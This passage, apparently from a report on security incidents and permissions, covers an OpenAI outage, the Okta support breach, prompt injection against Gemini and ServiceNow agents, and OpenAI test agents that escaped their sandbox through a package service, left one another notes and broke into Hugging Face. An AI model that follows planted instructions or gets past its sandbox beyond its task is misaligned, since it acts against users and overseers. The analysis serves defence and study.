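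A mistake in the service's configuration made every node carry out demanding operations on the API servers. Larger clusters had more nodes making these requests, and each request took more work. If the work per request rose in direct proportion to the number of nodes, the total load rose with the square of that number, so a cluster 100 times the size of the staging cluster would have had 10,000 times the load. OpenAI does not give the sizes, but this scaling is why a successful test on a small cluster showed so little about how large ones would behave.

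The engineers merged the change at 2:23 p.m. on 11 December, which started an automatic rollout. The new service went out to all the clusters between 2:51 and 3:20. (OpenAI's write-up also gives 3:12 as the deployment time, without explaining the difference.) In the large clusters, thousands of nodes began making their requests at the same time. The API servers could not keep up, and most of the large clusters lost their control planes.

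Users noticed nothing at first. A data plane can run largely without its control plane, but OpenAI's relied on it for DNS, the directory that programs in a cluster use to turn the name of a service into an address. Each node kept a temporary copy, or cache, of the addresses it had recently looked up, so programs could still find each other with slightly old addresses after DNS failed. The caches expired over the next 20 minutes. For most of that time the clusters looked healthy, and the rollout continued. Once the caches were empty, the nodes all needed fresh addresses at once, which put still more load on the control planes.

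Alerts reached the engineers at 3:13, and they identified the cause at 3:16, as the first customers began to have problems. The obvious fix was to remove the new service, but that required the control plane, which was too overloaded with the service's requests to accept the command.

They worked in parallel to shrink the clusters so that fewer nodes were making requests, block network access to the API servers so that no new requests could arrive, and add capacity so that the servers could work through the backlog. From 3:27 they also moved traffic away from the worst-hit clusters. The disruption peaked at 3:40, and the first cluster recovered at 4:36. Some others needed manual repair because so many programs were restarting and downloading what they needed at once. ChatGPT was mostly back at 5:45 and fully back at 7:01. The last clusters and OpenAI's service for software developers recovered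 at 7:38.

Finding the cause took three minutes from the first alert. Getting the first cluster back took another 80.

### A small permission, thousands of times over

OpenAI's write-up does not describe anyone exceeding their permissions. The engineers were allowed to install the service, and it was meant to collect data about the control plane, which it could hardly do without contacting it. Permission checks alone would not have caught the fault, because even a system with complete mediation would have checked and allowed each of the thousands of requests.

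Narrower permissions might have helped a little. OpenAI describes the resource-intensive operations as unintended, so perhaps the service did not need them, and a stricter list of allowed requests would have blocked them. But permissions do not normally limit how many copies of a program can make the same request in the same minute.

A service can also gain reach by being deployed so widely that a minor action, repeated everywhere it runs, does serious harm. This is a fourth source of reach, besides stored credentials, network connections and content that a more powerful party acts on. As OpenAI puts it, "Telemetry services have a very wide footprint." An inventory of permissions would have listed the new service as a harmless collector of statistics, which it was on any single node.

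Orion had broad reach both within a single agency, where it held credentials for much of the network, and worldwide, where the same update went to thousands of organisations. As in the OpenAI outage, the backdoor started from access that customers had knowingly given. Tighter permissions would have helped considerably in the SolarWinds case because the intruders wanted to move from Orion to other systems, whereas in OpenAI's case the requests caused the damage as soon as they arrived.

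### Slower rollouts, request limits and emergency access

OpenAI's main promise was to phase its rollouts properly. In a phased rollout, engineers install a change on a small part of the system, monitor it for a while, and extend it only if nothing has gone wrong, so that a fault harms only that part. OpenAI already monitored the health of its services during a rollout, and it promised to monitor the clusters and their control planes too.

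A phased rollout has to include at least one large cluster early. If OpenAI had started with its smallest clusters and worked upwards, the early phases would have gone as smoothly as the rehearsal. The wait between phases also has to be longer than a fault takes to show. OpenAI's whole rollout lasted 29 minutes and the cached addresses took about 20 minutes to expire, so five-minute phases would have achieved very little.

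Rolling out changes in phases slows them down. Five one-hour phases would have turned a half-hour job into an afternoon's work, a serious delay for a company that makes many changes a day. With security updates the delay is also dangerous, because every machine still waiting for the update has a flaw that intruders may already know about. CISA required agencies running Orion to install its updates within 48 hours. That allows a few phases of several hours each, which is long enough to reveal a fault like OpenAI's.

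Trying an update on a few machines first is not enough to catch a fault like Orion's. The backdoor was designed to cause no trouble, so a customer who tried the update on one server and waited three months would probably have seen nothing and then installed it everywhere. Guarding against hidden tampering requires checking where the software came from. SolarWinds now builds its products in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all three. This may be expensive for a small software company.

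A limit on request volume works faster than any phased rollout because nobody has to notice the problem first. The API servers would accept a certain number of requests a minute and reject the rest. A limit on each node would not be enough, because 5,000 nodes making 10 requests a minute each would still send the servers 50,000. The total also needs a limit, with some capacity reserved for engineers. It is hard to set that limit low enough to protect the servers but high enough to allow legitimate work at busy moments, such as a restart after an outage. The self-adjusting limits that OpenAI promised were for the resources a cluster needs when starting up, and would mainly speed up recovery.

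The third remedy is emergency, or "break-glass", access. OpenAI admitted that it had no guaranteed way to reach an API server under heavy load, and promised to build one. This would not have prevented the outage, but it could have removed much of the 80 minutes between the diagnosis and the first recovery. OpenAI also said it would make the data plane less dependent on the control plane, and test both by deliberately releasing bad changes to see whether its systems caught and reversed them.

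An inspector general found that CISA had no secure communications system for responding to the 2020 SolarWinds breach, according to Defense Daily's *SolarWinds Breach Revealed Shortcomings At CISA, DHS IG Report Shows*. This is a serious handicap when the intruders may be reading ordinary email.

An emergency login that works when everything else has failed and skips the usual limits is an especially attractive target for intruders. An organisation that creates one has to store it apart from its everyday credentials, raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it, and practise with it often enough that it works when needed.

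## Support tickets: the Okta breach of 2023

Unlike the agencies that ran Orion and chose to give it their credentials, customers of the American company Okta accidentally shared theirs in the autumn of 2023, in files they attached to support tickets.

Okta manages logins for more than 18,000 organisations. Employees log in to Okta once, and Okta then confirms their identity to their company's email, payroll and other programs. An administrator of a company's Okta account can add users and change how they log in, and can therefore influence who gets into nearly everything the company runs.

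Okta kept its support system separate from its production service, the live system that handles logins. On 20 October, Okta's chief security officer told customers that an intruder had viewed files in the support system but that the production service "has not been impacted" (Bradbury, 2023, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*). This was correct about Okta's servers, but some of the files contained working credentials for customers' accounts on the production service, and the intruder had already used them.

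### What a browser recording contains

When a website malfunctions for one customer, support staff often can't reproduce the fault on their own machines. Okta's staff therefore asked customers for HAR (HTTP Archive) files, which record the traffic between a browser and a website and let an engineer retrace what the browser did.

The recording can also include session tokens. After a user logs in, the website sends the browser a token, a string of characters usually stored in a cookie. The browser attaches it to each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Until the token expires or someone cancels it, anyone who presents it gets the user's privileges without needing the password or second factor. The University of Alaska's *Generate a HAR file for Troubleshooting* warns that a recording may even contain passwords typed into forms.

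Okta recommended that customers remove tokens from a recording before sending it. In *Five Lessons Learned From Okta's Support Site Breach*, Sanabria (2024) doubts that many customers did so or that Okta enforced the advice.

### The account that could read the tickets

Okta published its findings on 3 November 2023 in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023). From 28 September to 17 October, the intruder had access to files belonging to 134 customers, and used tokens from some of those files to take over Okta sessions at five of the customers. Three of the five have identified themselves: 1Password, which makes a password manager, and the security companies BeyondTrust and Cloudflare.

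The intruder used a service account, an account intended for programs rather than people, which could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's username and password to that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got these credentials by breaking into the employee's Google account or a personal device.

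Service accounts generally don't use a second authentication factor, because a program that runs at night has nobody there to enter a code (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023). The article quotes Dan Goodin of *Ars Technica*, who argued that Okta should have limited which network addresses could access the account and changed its credentials regularly. Goodin held Okta's senior staff responsible for these precautions, rather than the employee who saved the password.

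The account could not log in to any customer's systems, but an intruder could use it to take over an administrator's session at any customer that had recently sent in a recording with a live token. The intruder opened files from 134 customers but took over sessions at only five, presumably because tokens expire and not every attachment was a recording.

### What the customers noticed

1Password discovered the intruder on 29 September, when a member of its IT team received an automatic email about a report on the company's Okta administrators that the employee had not requested. According to 1Password's internal *Security Incident report* (2023), the intruder had taken over the session in which the same employee had made a recording for Okta's support staff. The intruder had also switched on another way of logging in and tried to use it on 2 October, but 1Password had removed it over the weekend.

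1Password then tried to work out how the token had leaked. Okta's logs showed that its support engineer had not opened the recording until after the intrusion. To check whether the logs were reliable, 1Password's security team downloaded the file from the support case, and the download appeared in the logs. The team concluded that nobody at Okta could have opened the file earlier. It was misled because its test covered only the usual way of accessing a file, and the intruder had used a different one.

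That left the employee's laptop as the most likely source of the compromise. The team took it offline and scanned it with the free version of a malware scanner, which found nothing. They also considered and ruled out the hotel Wi-Fi the employee had used to upload the file. On 19 October, the day before Okta's public announcement, 1Password still thought malware on the laptop was the most likely explanation.

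BeyondTrust correctly identified the cause within a day. On 2 October one of its administrators uploaded a recording at Okta's request. Within 30 minutes somebody was using the token from a network address in Malaysia, where the administrator had never logged in. The intruder apparently used a service that hides a user's real location. BeyondTrust allowed only company-managed devices to open the administrators' console, which kept the intruder out of it (BeyondTrust, 2023). Other functions had weaker rules, and the intruder created an account with a name like those of the company's real service accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring raised alerts, and its staff disabled the account before anyone used it.

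The administrator logged in with a type of security key that resists phishing, so BeyondTrust could quickly rule out a fake login page. Its staff also knew that they made browser recordings only in exceptional cases, and that the company had sent one to Okta half an hour before the trouble began. They warned Okta the same day and on 3 October asked it to involve its security team.

*How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reports that Cloudflare found an intruder in its Okta account on 18 October and traced the problem to Okta more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. The intruder had taken over two employees' accounts. Cloudflare and BeyondTrust both sell the kind of product they credit with saving them, so their praise for it deserves less weight. Okta's timeline, though, confirms that 1Password and BeyondTrust raised the alarm first.

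### Fourteen days in the wrong records

Okta began investigating on 29 September, the day 1Password reported the problem, and met with 1Password on each of the next three days. In The Record's *Okta defends 2-week gap in response to identity token theft*, Bradbury says Okta first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password, the two most common causes of stolen tokens. This was a reasonable guess with one victim, but it became much less reasonable on 2 October, when a second customer reported the same kind of intrusion soon after sending Okta the same kind of file.

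The investigators examined the support system, which an outside vendor supplied. The system logged one type of event, tied to the file, when a user opened a file from within a support case, and another type, under a different record number, when a user went to the general list of files. The investigators read the events linked to support cases, so they missed the intruder's activity, which had gone through the list.

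Okta had the evidence for the whole 14 days, but its staff did not know that the vendor's system recorded the same action in two ways. More log storage would not have helped them, though it would have helped the federal agencies that lacked records of the SolarWinds intrusion.

On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta a network address that the intruder had used. The investigators could now search for everything done from that address, however the system had labelled it. By 16 October they had found the service account, and they disabled it the next day. They also cancelled the tokens in the files they knew the intruder had taken.

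The list of files was incomplete because the logs lacked the last hours of the intruder's access. Okta noticed the gap on 18 October and found that some records had arrived late. The full logs showed more stolen recordings, and Okta cancelled the tokens in them on 19 October, the day it identified Cloudflare as the fifth target. The delay probably explains how someone could use a Cloudflare token on 18 October, after Okta had shut the intruder out. Zaman and colleagues inferred that the intruder still had access to the support system that day, but a token copied on the 17th and used on the 18th would fit the evidence equally well.

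Okta made a similar mistake with a report that the intruder had downloaded on 28 September. Investigators reran the report to see what it contained, but they left on filters that the intruder had apparently removed. According to The Record's *Okta security breach affected all customer support system users* (2023), they noticed only later that the intruder's file was considerably larger than theirs. The intruder's file listed the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system, except some government customers who used a separate system.

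Okta announced this on 29 November, almost six weeks after telling customers who was affected. Axios reported the change in *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023). The 1% figure covers the 134 customers who had lost files, while most of the others had lost a list of contacts. Okta said that the only contact details for 99.6% of the people on the list were a name and an email address, and that it had no evidence that anyone was exploiting them.

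Even so, the list was of some use to an intruder because many of the people on it were Okta administrators. Okta said that 94% of its customers required a second factor from their administrators, which leaves more than 1,000 customers that did not. An intruder can also get around a second factor by persuading a help desk to reset it. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) noted that, weeks before the breach, attackers had persuaded employees of two casino companies, Caesars and MGM, to reset the login requirements for Okta administrators.

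An outside forensic firm, Stroz Friedberg, later found no malicious activity beyond what Okta had reported by then.

### Secrets that stayed behind

Zaman and colleagues wrote in October that Cloudflare had contained the intrusion before the intruders could secure lasting access, but within a month someone had broken in again. The Okta breach had exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas admit in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the company set out to replace them all but missed one token and three service accounts, which staff had believed were not in use.

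From 14 November, an intruder used credentials stolen in the Okta breach to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki, its bug tracker and some of its source code. The intruder opened 36 of about two million tickets, including some about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. Cloudflare noticed on 23 November and removed the intruder the next day. Its internal barriers had kept the intruder away from customer data and the global network. The company still replaced more than 5,000 credentials and deleted every browser recording from its wiki, in case any contained tokens.

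Staff who believe a credential is unused have a good reason to cancel it, because nobody should miss it. Leaving it active saves a few minutes but relies on that belief being right.

Customers also type secrets straight into tickets. In August 2025, intruders stole the text of Cloudflare's support cases through Salesloft Drift, a chatbot connected to its customer database. Cloudflare (2025) searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens that gave programs access to its platform. Customers had pasted them in, unasked, while explaining a problem, and any employee, contractor or AI agent that reads tickets could have found them. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

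### What each remedy would have stopped

Disabling the service account ended the intruder's access to the support system but did not invalidate tokens the intruder had already copied, so timing mattered most. If Okta had found the account on 29 September, BeyondTrust's recording would have been safe, because BeyondTrust uploaded it three days later. Okta also blocked personal Google profiles in the browsers of work laptops, which would have kept the service account's password out of the employee's Google account if it had been in place earlier. Restricting where the service account could log in from, as Goodin suggested, would have covered more cases, including a password that leaked in some other way.

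Okta added detection rules for the support system but did not describe them. A rule that flagged a service account opening many customers' attachments might well have cut the 14 days to one or two. To protect BeyondTrust from an intruder already in the system, the rule would have had to trigger within minutes, and someone would have had to act on the alert at once. A prompt response cannot be assumed, since Target did not act promptly on its alerts.

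Okta also released a feature that ties an administrator's session to a network location, so that a change of network forces a new login. This would probably have stopped the attacks on 1Password and BeyondTrust, where attackers used the stolen tokens from networks that the real administrators were not using. The token is still in the file, but it is much less useful to a thief. At first customers had to turn the feature on themselves, and it is inconvenient for people who travel, such as the 1Password employee at the hotel.

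The Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025 tested a stricter version of the idea. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the intruders tried a stolen token on Okta's customer database, which accepted connections only from a list of approved addresses, and the attempt failed. Zscaler, another security company, had no such list and lost customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July but left the token active, planning to retire it by the end of August. The thefts came in mid-August. The same attackers targeted both companies that month, though two companies are a small sample. Bradbury told CyberScoop that setting up these lists can take days or weeks of testing, and that many software suppliers don't support them.

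Removing the tokens from the recordings would have prevented all five takeovers, though not the theft of the contact list. This is the strongest of the remedies and the hardest to apply consistently. Cloudflare released a free tool for cleaning recordings soon after the breach, and Google's Chrome browser has left cookies and authorisation data out of recordings by default since version 130. But engineers sometimes need that data, especially when the fault is in the login itself. The software company Posit tells customers on its support page *What is a HAR file?* that its engineers need the missing data in most cases, and asks them to include it.

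A customer who has to send a complete recording can end the session first, which should make the token in it useless. An employer can also enforce the cleaning. Cloudflare (2026) sells a filter that blocks employees from uploading uncleaned recordings or redirects them to the cleaning tool. Sanabria says the company that asks for the files should assume that customers will ignore its warnings, and should remove the secrets itself when the files arrive. That seems better, since one support department can clean the files of thousands of customers. The department would also have to search the text of the tickets, or it would miss tokens like the 104 that Cloudflare found.

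## Scheduling and ticketing with AI assistants: Gemini and ServiceNow in 2025

The intruder in Okta's support system needed a stolen password to read tickets, but when an AI assistant handles the tickets, an attacker may only need to submit one. In 2025 researchers demonstrated this kind of attack on two products, using accounts they had set up themselves. One team sent calendar invitations that led Google's assistant, Gemini, to open the windows of a flat. A researcher at the security company AppOmni filed a ticket in ServiceNow, which companies use to run their help desks, and received the contents of another ticket that the researcher's account had no permission to read.

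### Orders in somebody else's text

Suppose a user asks an assistant what is on their calendar this week. The assistant fetches the entries, including one from a stranger, and if that entry contains an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the instruction in material the assistant reads for someone else instead of typing it to the assistant. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as places where attackers can hide such instructions.

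A calendar invitation has no permissions of its own, but an assistant that reads it may be able to search the user's email, delete appointments and switch on the heating. A successful injection lets the sender use some of those permissions. The assistant is then a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, but it is easier to confuse because a language model can treat any sentence as an instruction, whereas the compiler accepted a file name only where it expected one.

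An invitation can also affect more devices as the user connects them to the assistant, without further action by the sender. If the user connects a smart lock in June, an invitation sent in January may then be able to affect the front door.

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warned about such arrangements in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). One of their examples of overly broad permissions is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the user who asks. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice is sensible, but summarising the day's meetings looks low-risk and non-sensitive.

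### What an invitation could make Gemini do

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, tested Gemini on the web and on phones, and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They assumed an attacker with ordinary computing skills who knew the victim's email address and could send an email, an invitation or a shared file. The victim then had to ask the assistant about meetings or messages, as many people do several times a day.

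Google Calendar lets users accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond to the email. The researchers expected most people to keep the default. A stricter setting would not stop every attacker, because the attackers they considered included a spouse or boss trying to find out where the victim was.

Gemini uses one main model to plan the work and specialised agents to handle the calendar, email, home devices and so on. Google had put barriers between these agents so that only the main model could launch one and each agent's working material stayed private. But an agent has to report its results to the main model, and the results of a calendar search include text that other people wrote, so a stranger's words could still reach the main model.

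Some of the results were only annoying, such as when the assistant promoted an investment or deleted an appointment. In other tests it read out abuse, turned on the lights and the boiler, or opened the windows. On Android phones it could also launch other apps, which allowed the researchers to start a video call showing the user, find the user's approximate location and extract meeting titles and email subjects. The researchers described 14 threats but did not demonstrate two of them. One was disinformation planted in the assistant's long-term memory, which another researcher had already demonstrated. The other was a worm, a malicious message that would spread itself through the victim's contacts.

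### How the researchers scored the threats

Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk-assessment method from a cybersecurity standard for cars, which combines a threat's impact with its likelihood.

The overall impact is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Opening the windows is rated severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy, because somebody could photograph the occupant, so its overall impact is critical.

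Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. By the researchers' definitions, most of the attacks need only a laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2) and the victim's email address (2). The attacker can strike at any time (3) after less than a day's preparation (3), and the victim only has to ask a routine question (2). These scores average 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as very likely. Phishing scores lower because the victim also has to type in confidential details.

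A score of this kind measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone tries it, so the ratings from Nassi and colleagues are better read as a warning about what an attacker could do than as a forecast. They cite the scarcity of real attacks as one reason the industry took the risk lightly.

The researchers report that 73% of the threats rated high or worse, though their list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. They then re-estimated the ratings, assuming the assistant had a set of defences they proposed.

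| Threats | Rating before | Estimated rating after |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive content, boiler, lights, finding the user's location | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The proposed defences include stricter separation between agents, fixed rules for spotting suspicious inputs and outputs, and a limit on how many agents or tools one request can set off. The assistant would also ask the user before acting on outside material. Another proposal is to run a request twice, with and without the outside text. If the assistant responds to a question about the week's meetings by opening a window only when a stranger's invitation is included, the invitation probably caused it, and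 the assistant should ask the user before going further.

The defences don't make an open window less harmful, so the risk ratings fell only because the likelihood score did. The researchers made an informed guess that an attacker would now need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of specialised processors, details of the defences and months of preparation. With those requirements, the average falls to 7/6, or about 1.17, just under the 1.2 cutoff for an unlikely attack. If preparation took weeks instead of months, the average would rise to 1.33, and all six threats now rated medium would go back to high.

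### Google's five layers

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix the problems. In June, Google described five layers of defence it had added to supplement training that makes Gemini better at ignoring planted instructions.

1. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise malicious instructions, screen emails and files and filter out harmful content.
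2. Reminders placed around the material tell Gemini to stick to the user's task.
3. Gemini removes suspicious links and does not display images from outside addresses, since either can carry stolen data to an attacker.
4. Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
5. A notice tells the user when one of the defences has blocked something.

According to Nassi and colleagues, these defences were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests. In a statement included in their paper, Google described the attacks as theoretical, although the researchers had filmed them. But Google also treated the findings as urgent. It reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that its defences withstood them, but gave no success rates.

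The first two layers depend on software correctly judging what text means, so an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it gets past them. The confirmation step doesn't have that weakness, but it relies on the user paying attention. Someone who asks about tomorrow's meetings and then has to approve opening the windows will probably notice, but could much more easily approve an extra calendar entry without thinking.

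### Calendar attacks since the study

In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported an attack that used a calendar invitation. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes how, when a user asked about the day's schedule, text planted in the invitation could lead Gemini to summarise the user's private meetings in a new calendar event that the attacker could read. The user received a harmless answer. Miggo emphasised that the planted text resembled an ordinary request, so a filter looking for suspicious phrases would have found little. Google confirmed the flaw and had fixed it by 19 January, when SiliconANGLE covered the report in *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

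That was seven months after Google described its five layers. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, concedes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google collects new attacks from its red teams, outside researchers and public reports, and uses software to generate variations on them. It retrains its classifiers on some variations and tests them on others, then compares how often simulated attacks succeed with and without a defence. Google can change fixed rules, such as which actions need confirmation, more quickly because they need no retraining. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no figures.

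Google's automated red team also casts some doubt on the lower ratings in the 2025 study. If software can generate and refine attacks in bulk, a determined attacker may not need months of specialist work.

In October 2026, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

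Malicious calendar invitations have also become much more common, though the campaigns reported so far target people rather than AI assistants. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted a few thousand emails carrying them in April, more than 118,000 in September and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. Another company, Sublime Security, recorded a thirteenfold rise in August alone. Both companies sell email security, so they benefit from alarming figures, but both recorded a sharp increase. The invitations mostly lead to fake Microsoft login pages.

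Email and calendars work through different systems, so a filter may quarantine an email while the meeting it created stays on the calendar. An assistant asked about the week could then read that entry, even though the company's filter had rejected the email. Zorz recommends that security teams make sure removing a malicious email also removes its calendar event.

### Whose permissions a ServiceNow agent uses

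ServiceNow's Now Assist provides AI agents that sort and summarise tickets and update records. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, tested what happens when an agent reads a malicious ticket. The Hacker News (2025) reported the results in November.

Costello created an account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket containing instructions for an agent. An agent was then asked, from an administrator's account, to categorise the ticket. That agent called on a second agent, which could read and change records. AppOmni reports that the contents of a restricted ticket ended up in the low-privileged user's own ticket. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role and emailed records outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

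The agents could do this because they were using the administrator's permissions. By default, as ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains, an agent runs with the identity of whoever starts it. ServiceNow first checks whether that user may start the agent. If the agent calls on another, ServiceNow checks the second one against the identity the first is using. In Costello's test, that was the administrator's identity at every step, so the checks passed. None of them considered who had written the ticket. (Some newer access rules for agents, such as the SEAGENT system, do track where text came from.)

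Three other defaults helped. ServiceNow's standard language model could search for other agents to help with a task, agents deployed in the same place automatically joined the same team, and each newly published agent was visible to its teammates. These defaults made complicated requests easier to handle, but they also let an agent with a harmless job call on a much more powerful one.

### Intended behaviour or vulnerability?

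ServiceNow told AppOmni that the system worked as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly.

There is a reasonable case for the default, because an agent that runs as the user who starts it should not be able to do anything that user could not. The alternative, a dedicated "AI user" with fixed and possibly greater permissions, could let a low-privileged user misuse the agent simply by asking. Costello told The Hacker News that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings.

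In October 2025, AppOmni reported a flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform that could have let people impersonate legitimate users without logging in, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. ServiceNow accepted it as a vulnerability with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and on 30 October it fixed most of the systems it hosts. There the system failed to establish who was making a request, whereas in the ticket test it identified the administrator correctly and still produced the wrong result.

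But the customer had a rule that this user could not read other people's tickets, and the user read one. A leak of a confidential ticket would still be a problem for a company even if each component had followed its documentation. Google faced a similar problem, in which a stranger could use text to exploit the user's permissions, and treated it as a fault to fix in its own product.

How a supplier classifies a security problem also determines who has to fix it. A supplier that accepts the problem as a vulnerability can issue a patch and install it on the systems it runs for customers. If the supplier calls it intended behaviour, each customer has to find and change the relevant settings, and many won't.

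AppOmni has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells AgentGuard, which watches for such attacks. Costello built the product and recommends it in his article. This is a good reason to discount his warning that organisations not closely examining their settings are "likely already at risk", but a much weaker reason to doubt the finding itself, since ServiceNow's documentation confirms whose permissions an agent uses. ServiceNow had its own interest in avoiding another vulnerability notice.

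The ServiceNow problem is probably best described as an insecure default. Running agents with the user's permissions is defensible, but ServiceNow could have put new agents in separate teams and let customers group them when a task required it. Customers who never opened the settings page would then have had the safer setup.

### What the recommended settings would have stopped

AppOmni's main recommendation is supervised execution, in which a person must approve an agent's sensitive actions. In Costello's test, the administrator could have seen that the agent, asked to categorise one ticket, was about to copy text from another. An administrator who approves dozens of routine changes a day might still approve it without checking. Agents that start automatically are harder to supervise, because they have no user in the conversation. AppOmni also warns against a setting, off by default, that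 makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any one of them does.

Separating the agents into teams by task would have stopped the categorising agent from using the one that could change records. This works even when nobody is monitoring the agents. But some jobs need both kinds of agent, and AppOmni acknowledges that separation only limits an attacker to what the agents on one team can do.

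ServiceNow's documentation describes a further control called role masking, which restricts the roles an agent may use when it runs as a user. An administrator could then start a categorising agent without giving it every administrative power. This applies least privilege to a single job, and could have stopped an agent from granting the administrator role. It would not necessarily have protected the restricted ticket, because an agent that must read and edit all tickets can still copy the contents of one into another.

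Monitoring is the last resort. AppOmni suggests comparing the task an agent received with the tools it used, and ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* describes the company's own monitor for prompt injection. The comparison must be fast to prevent a leak, because an agent can copy a ticket very quickly.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical system for sorting support tickets that checks permissions when it starts and keeps relying on those results. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component gains access to customer accounts and then reaches the agents that handle refunds. Checking permissions on every request, known as complete mediation, would help there, but not against Costello's ticket. The agencies also warn that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

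### The Binance theft of October 2026

In October 2026 North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in an attack that involved one of the company's own AI tools. Binance disclosed this on 3 November, when it published its initial findings. The operation had begun in June. Its steps included a fake interview, a tampered developer tool and the AI tool, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

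Commentators disagreed about how much AI had mattered. On 30 October, before Binance had published anything, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted Eric Schiffer's prediction that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking. In the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blamed staff who wrote software by instructing an AI.

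Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gave a narrower account in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. On 20 October the intruders used the internal AI tool to help reach two more engineers' computers. Segal considers this the only new element. The other steps included a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and "none of it required a model". Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, so fake interviews help its business, but that gives him little reason to play down the AI tool.

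Segal is probably right about the theft as a whole. The tool helped with lateral movement, which intruders at Target managed without AI. How much it mattered depends on whether the Binance thieves could have reached those two computers another way. Either way, a narrower deployment permission might have protected the money. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected with the affected engineers.

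## A package service: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the attacks on Gemini and ServiceNow, this one did not involve a person planting text for an AI assistant to read. OpenAI had given the agents no direct internet access, but it let them install software packages through an internal service. Between 8 and 13 July, they misused that service to reach the internet and then entered Hugging Face's production systems.

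OpenAI released the fullest account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. OpenAI's staff had noticed misuse of the package service in late May, late June and early July, but the agents still got onto the internet.

### A sandbox with one opening

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside. Agents that write software need packages, but downloading them from public collections would have required connecting every sandbox to the internet. Partly for security, OpenAI instead hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages from outside and keeps copies for internal users.

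The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Two models took part in the intrusion. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with more safeguards.

### What staff saw in May and June

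By 12 May, agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another on the package service. By 26 May, some had used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

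Unlike Target's security team, which had misjudged what its alert meant, OpenAI's responders had identified the test, the service and the misuse. They misjudged how much it mattered. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. A plausible guess is that people expect a hacking test to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the scanning seemed less alarming than it would have from almost any other program.

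The agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before the alert. OpenAI discovered this only after the service broke down.

### An outage and a quick restart

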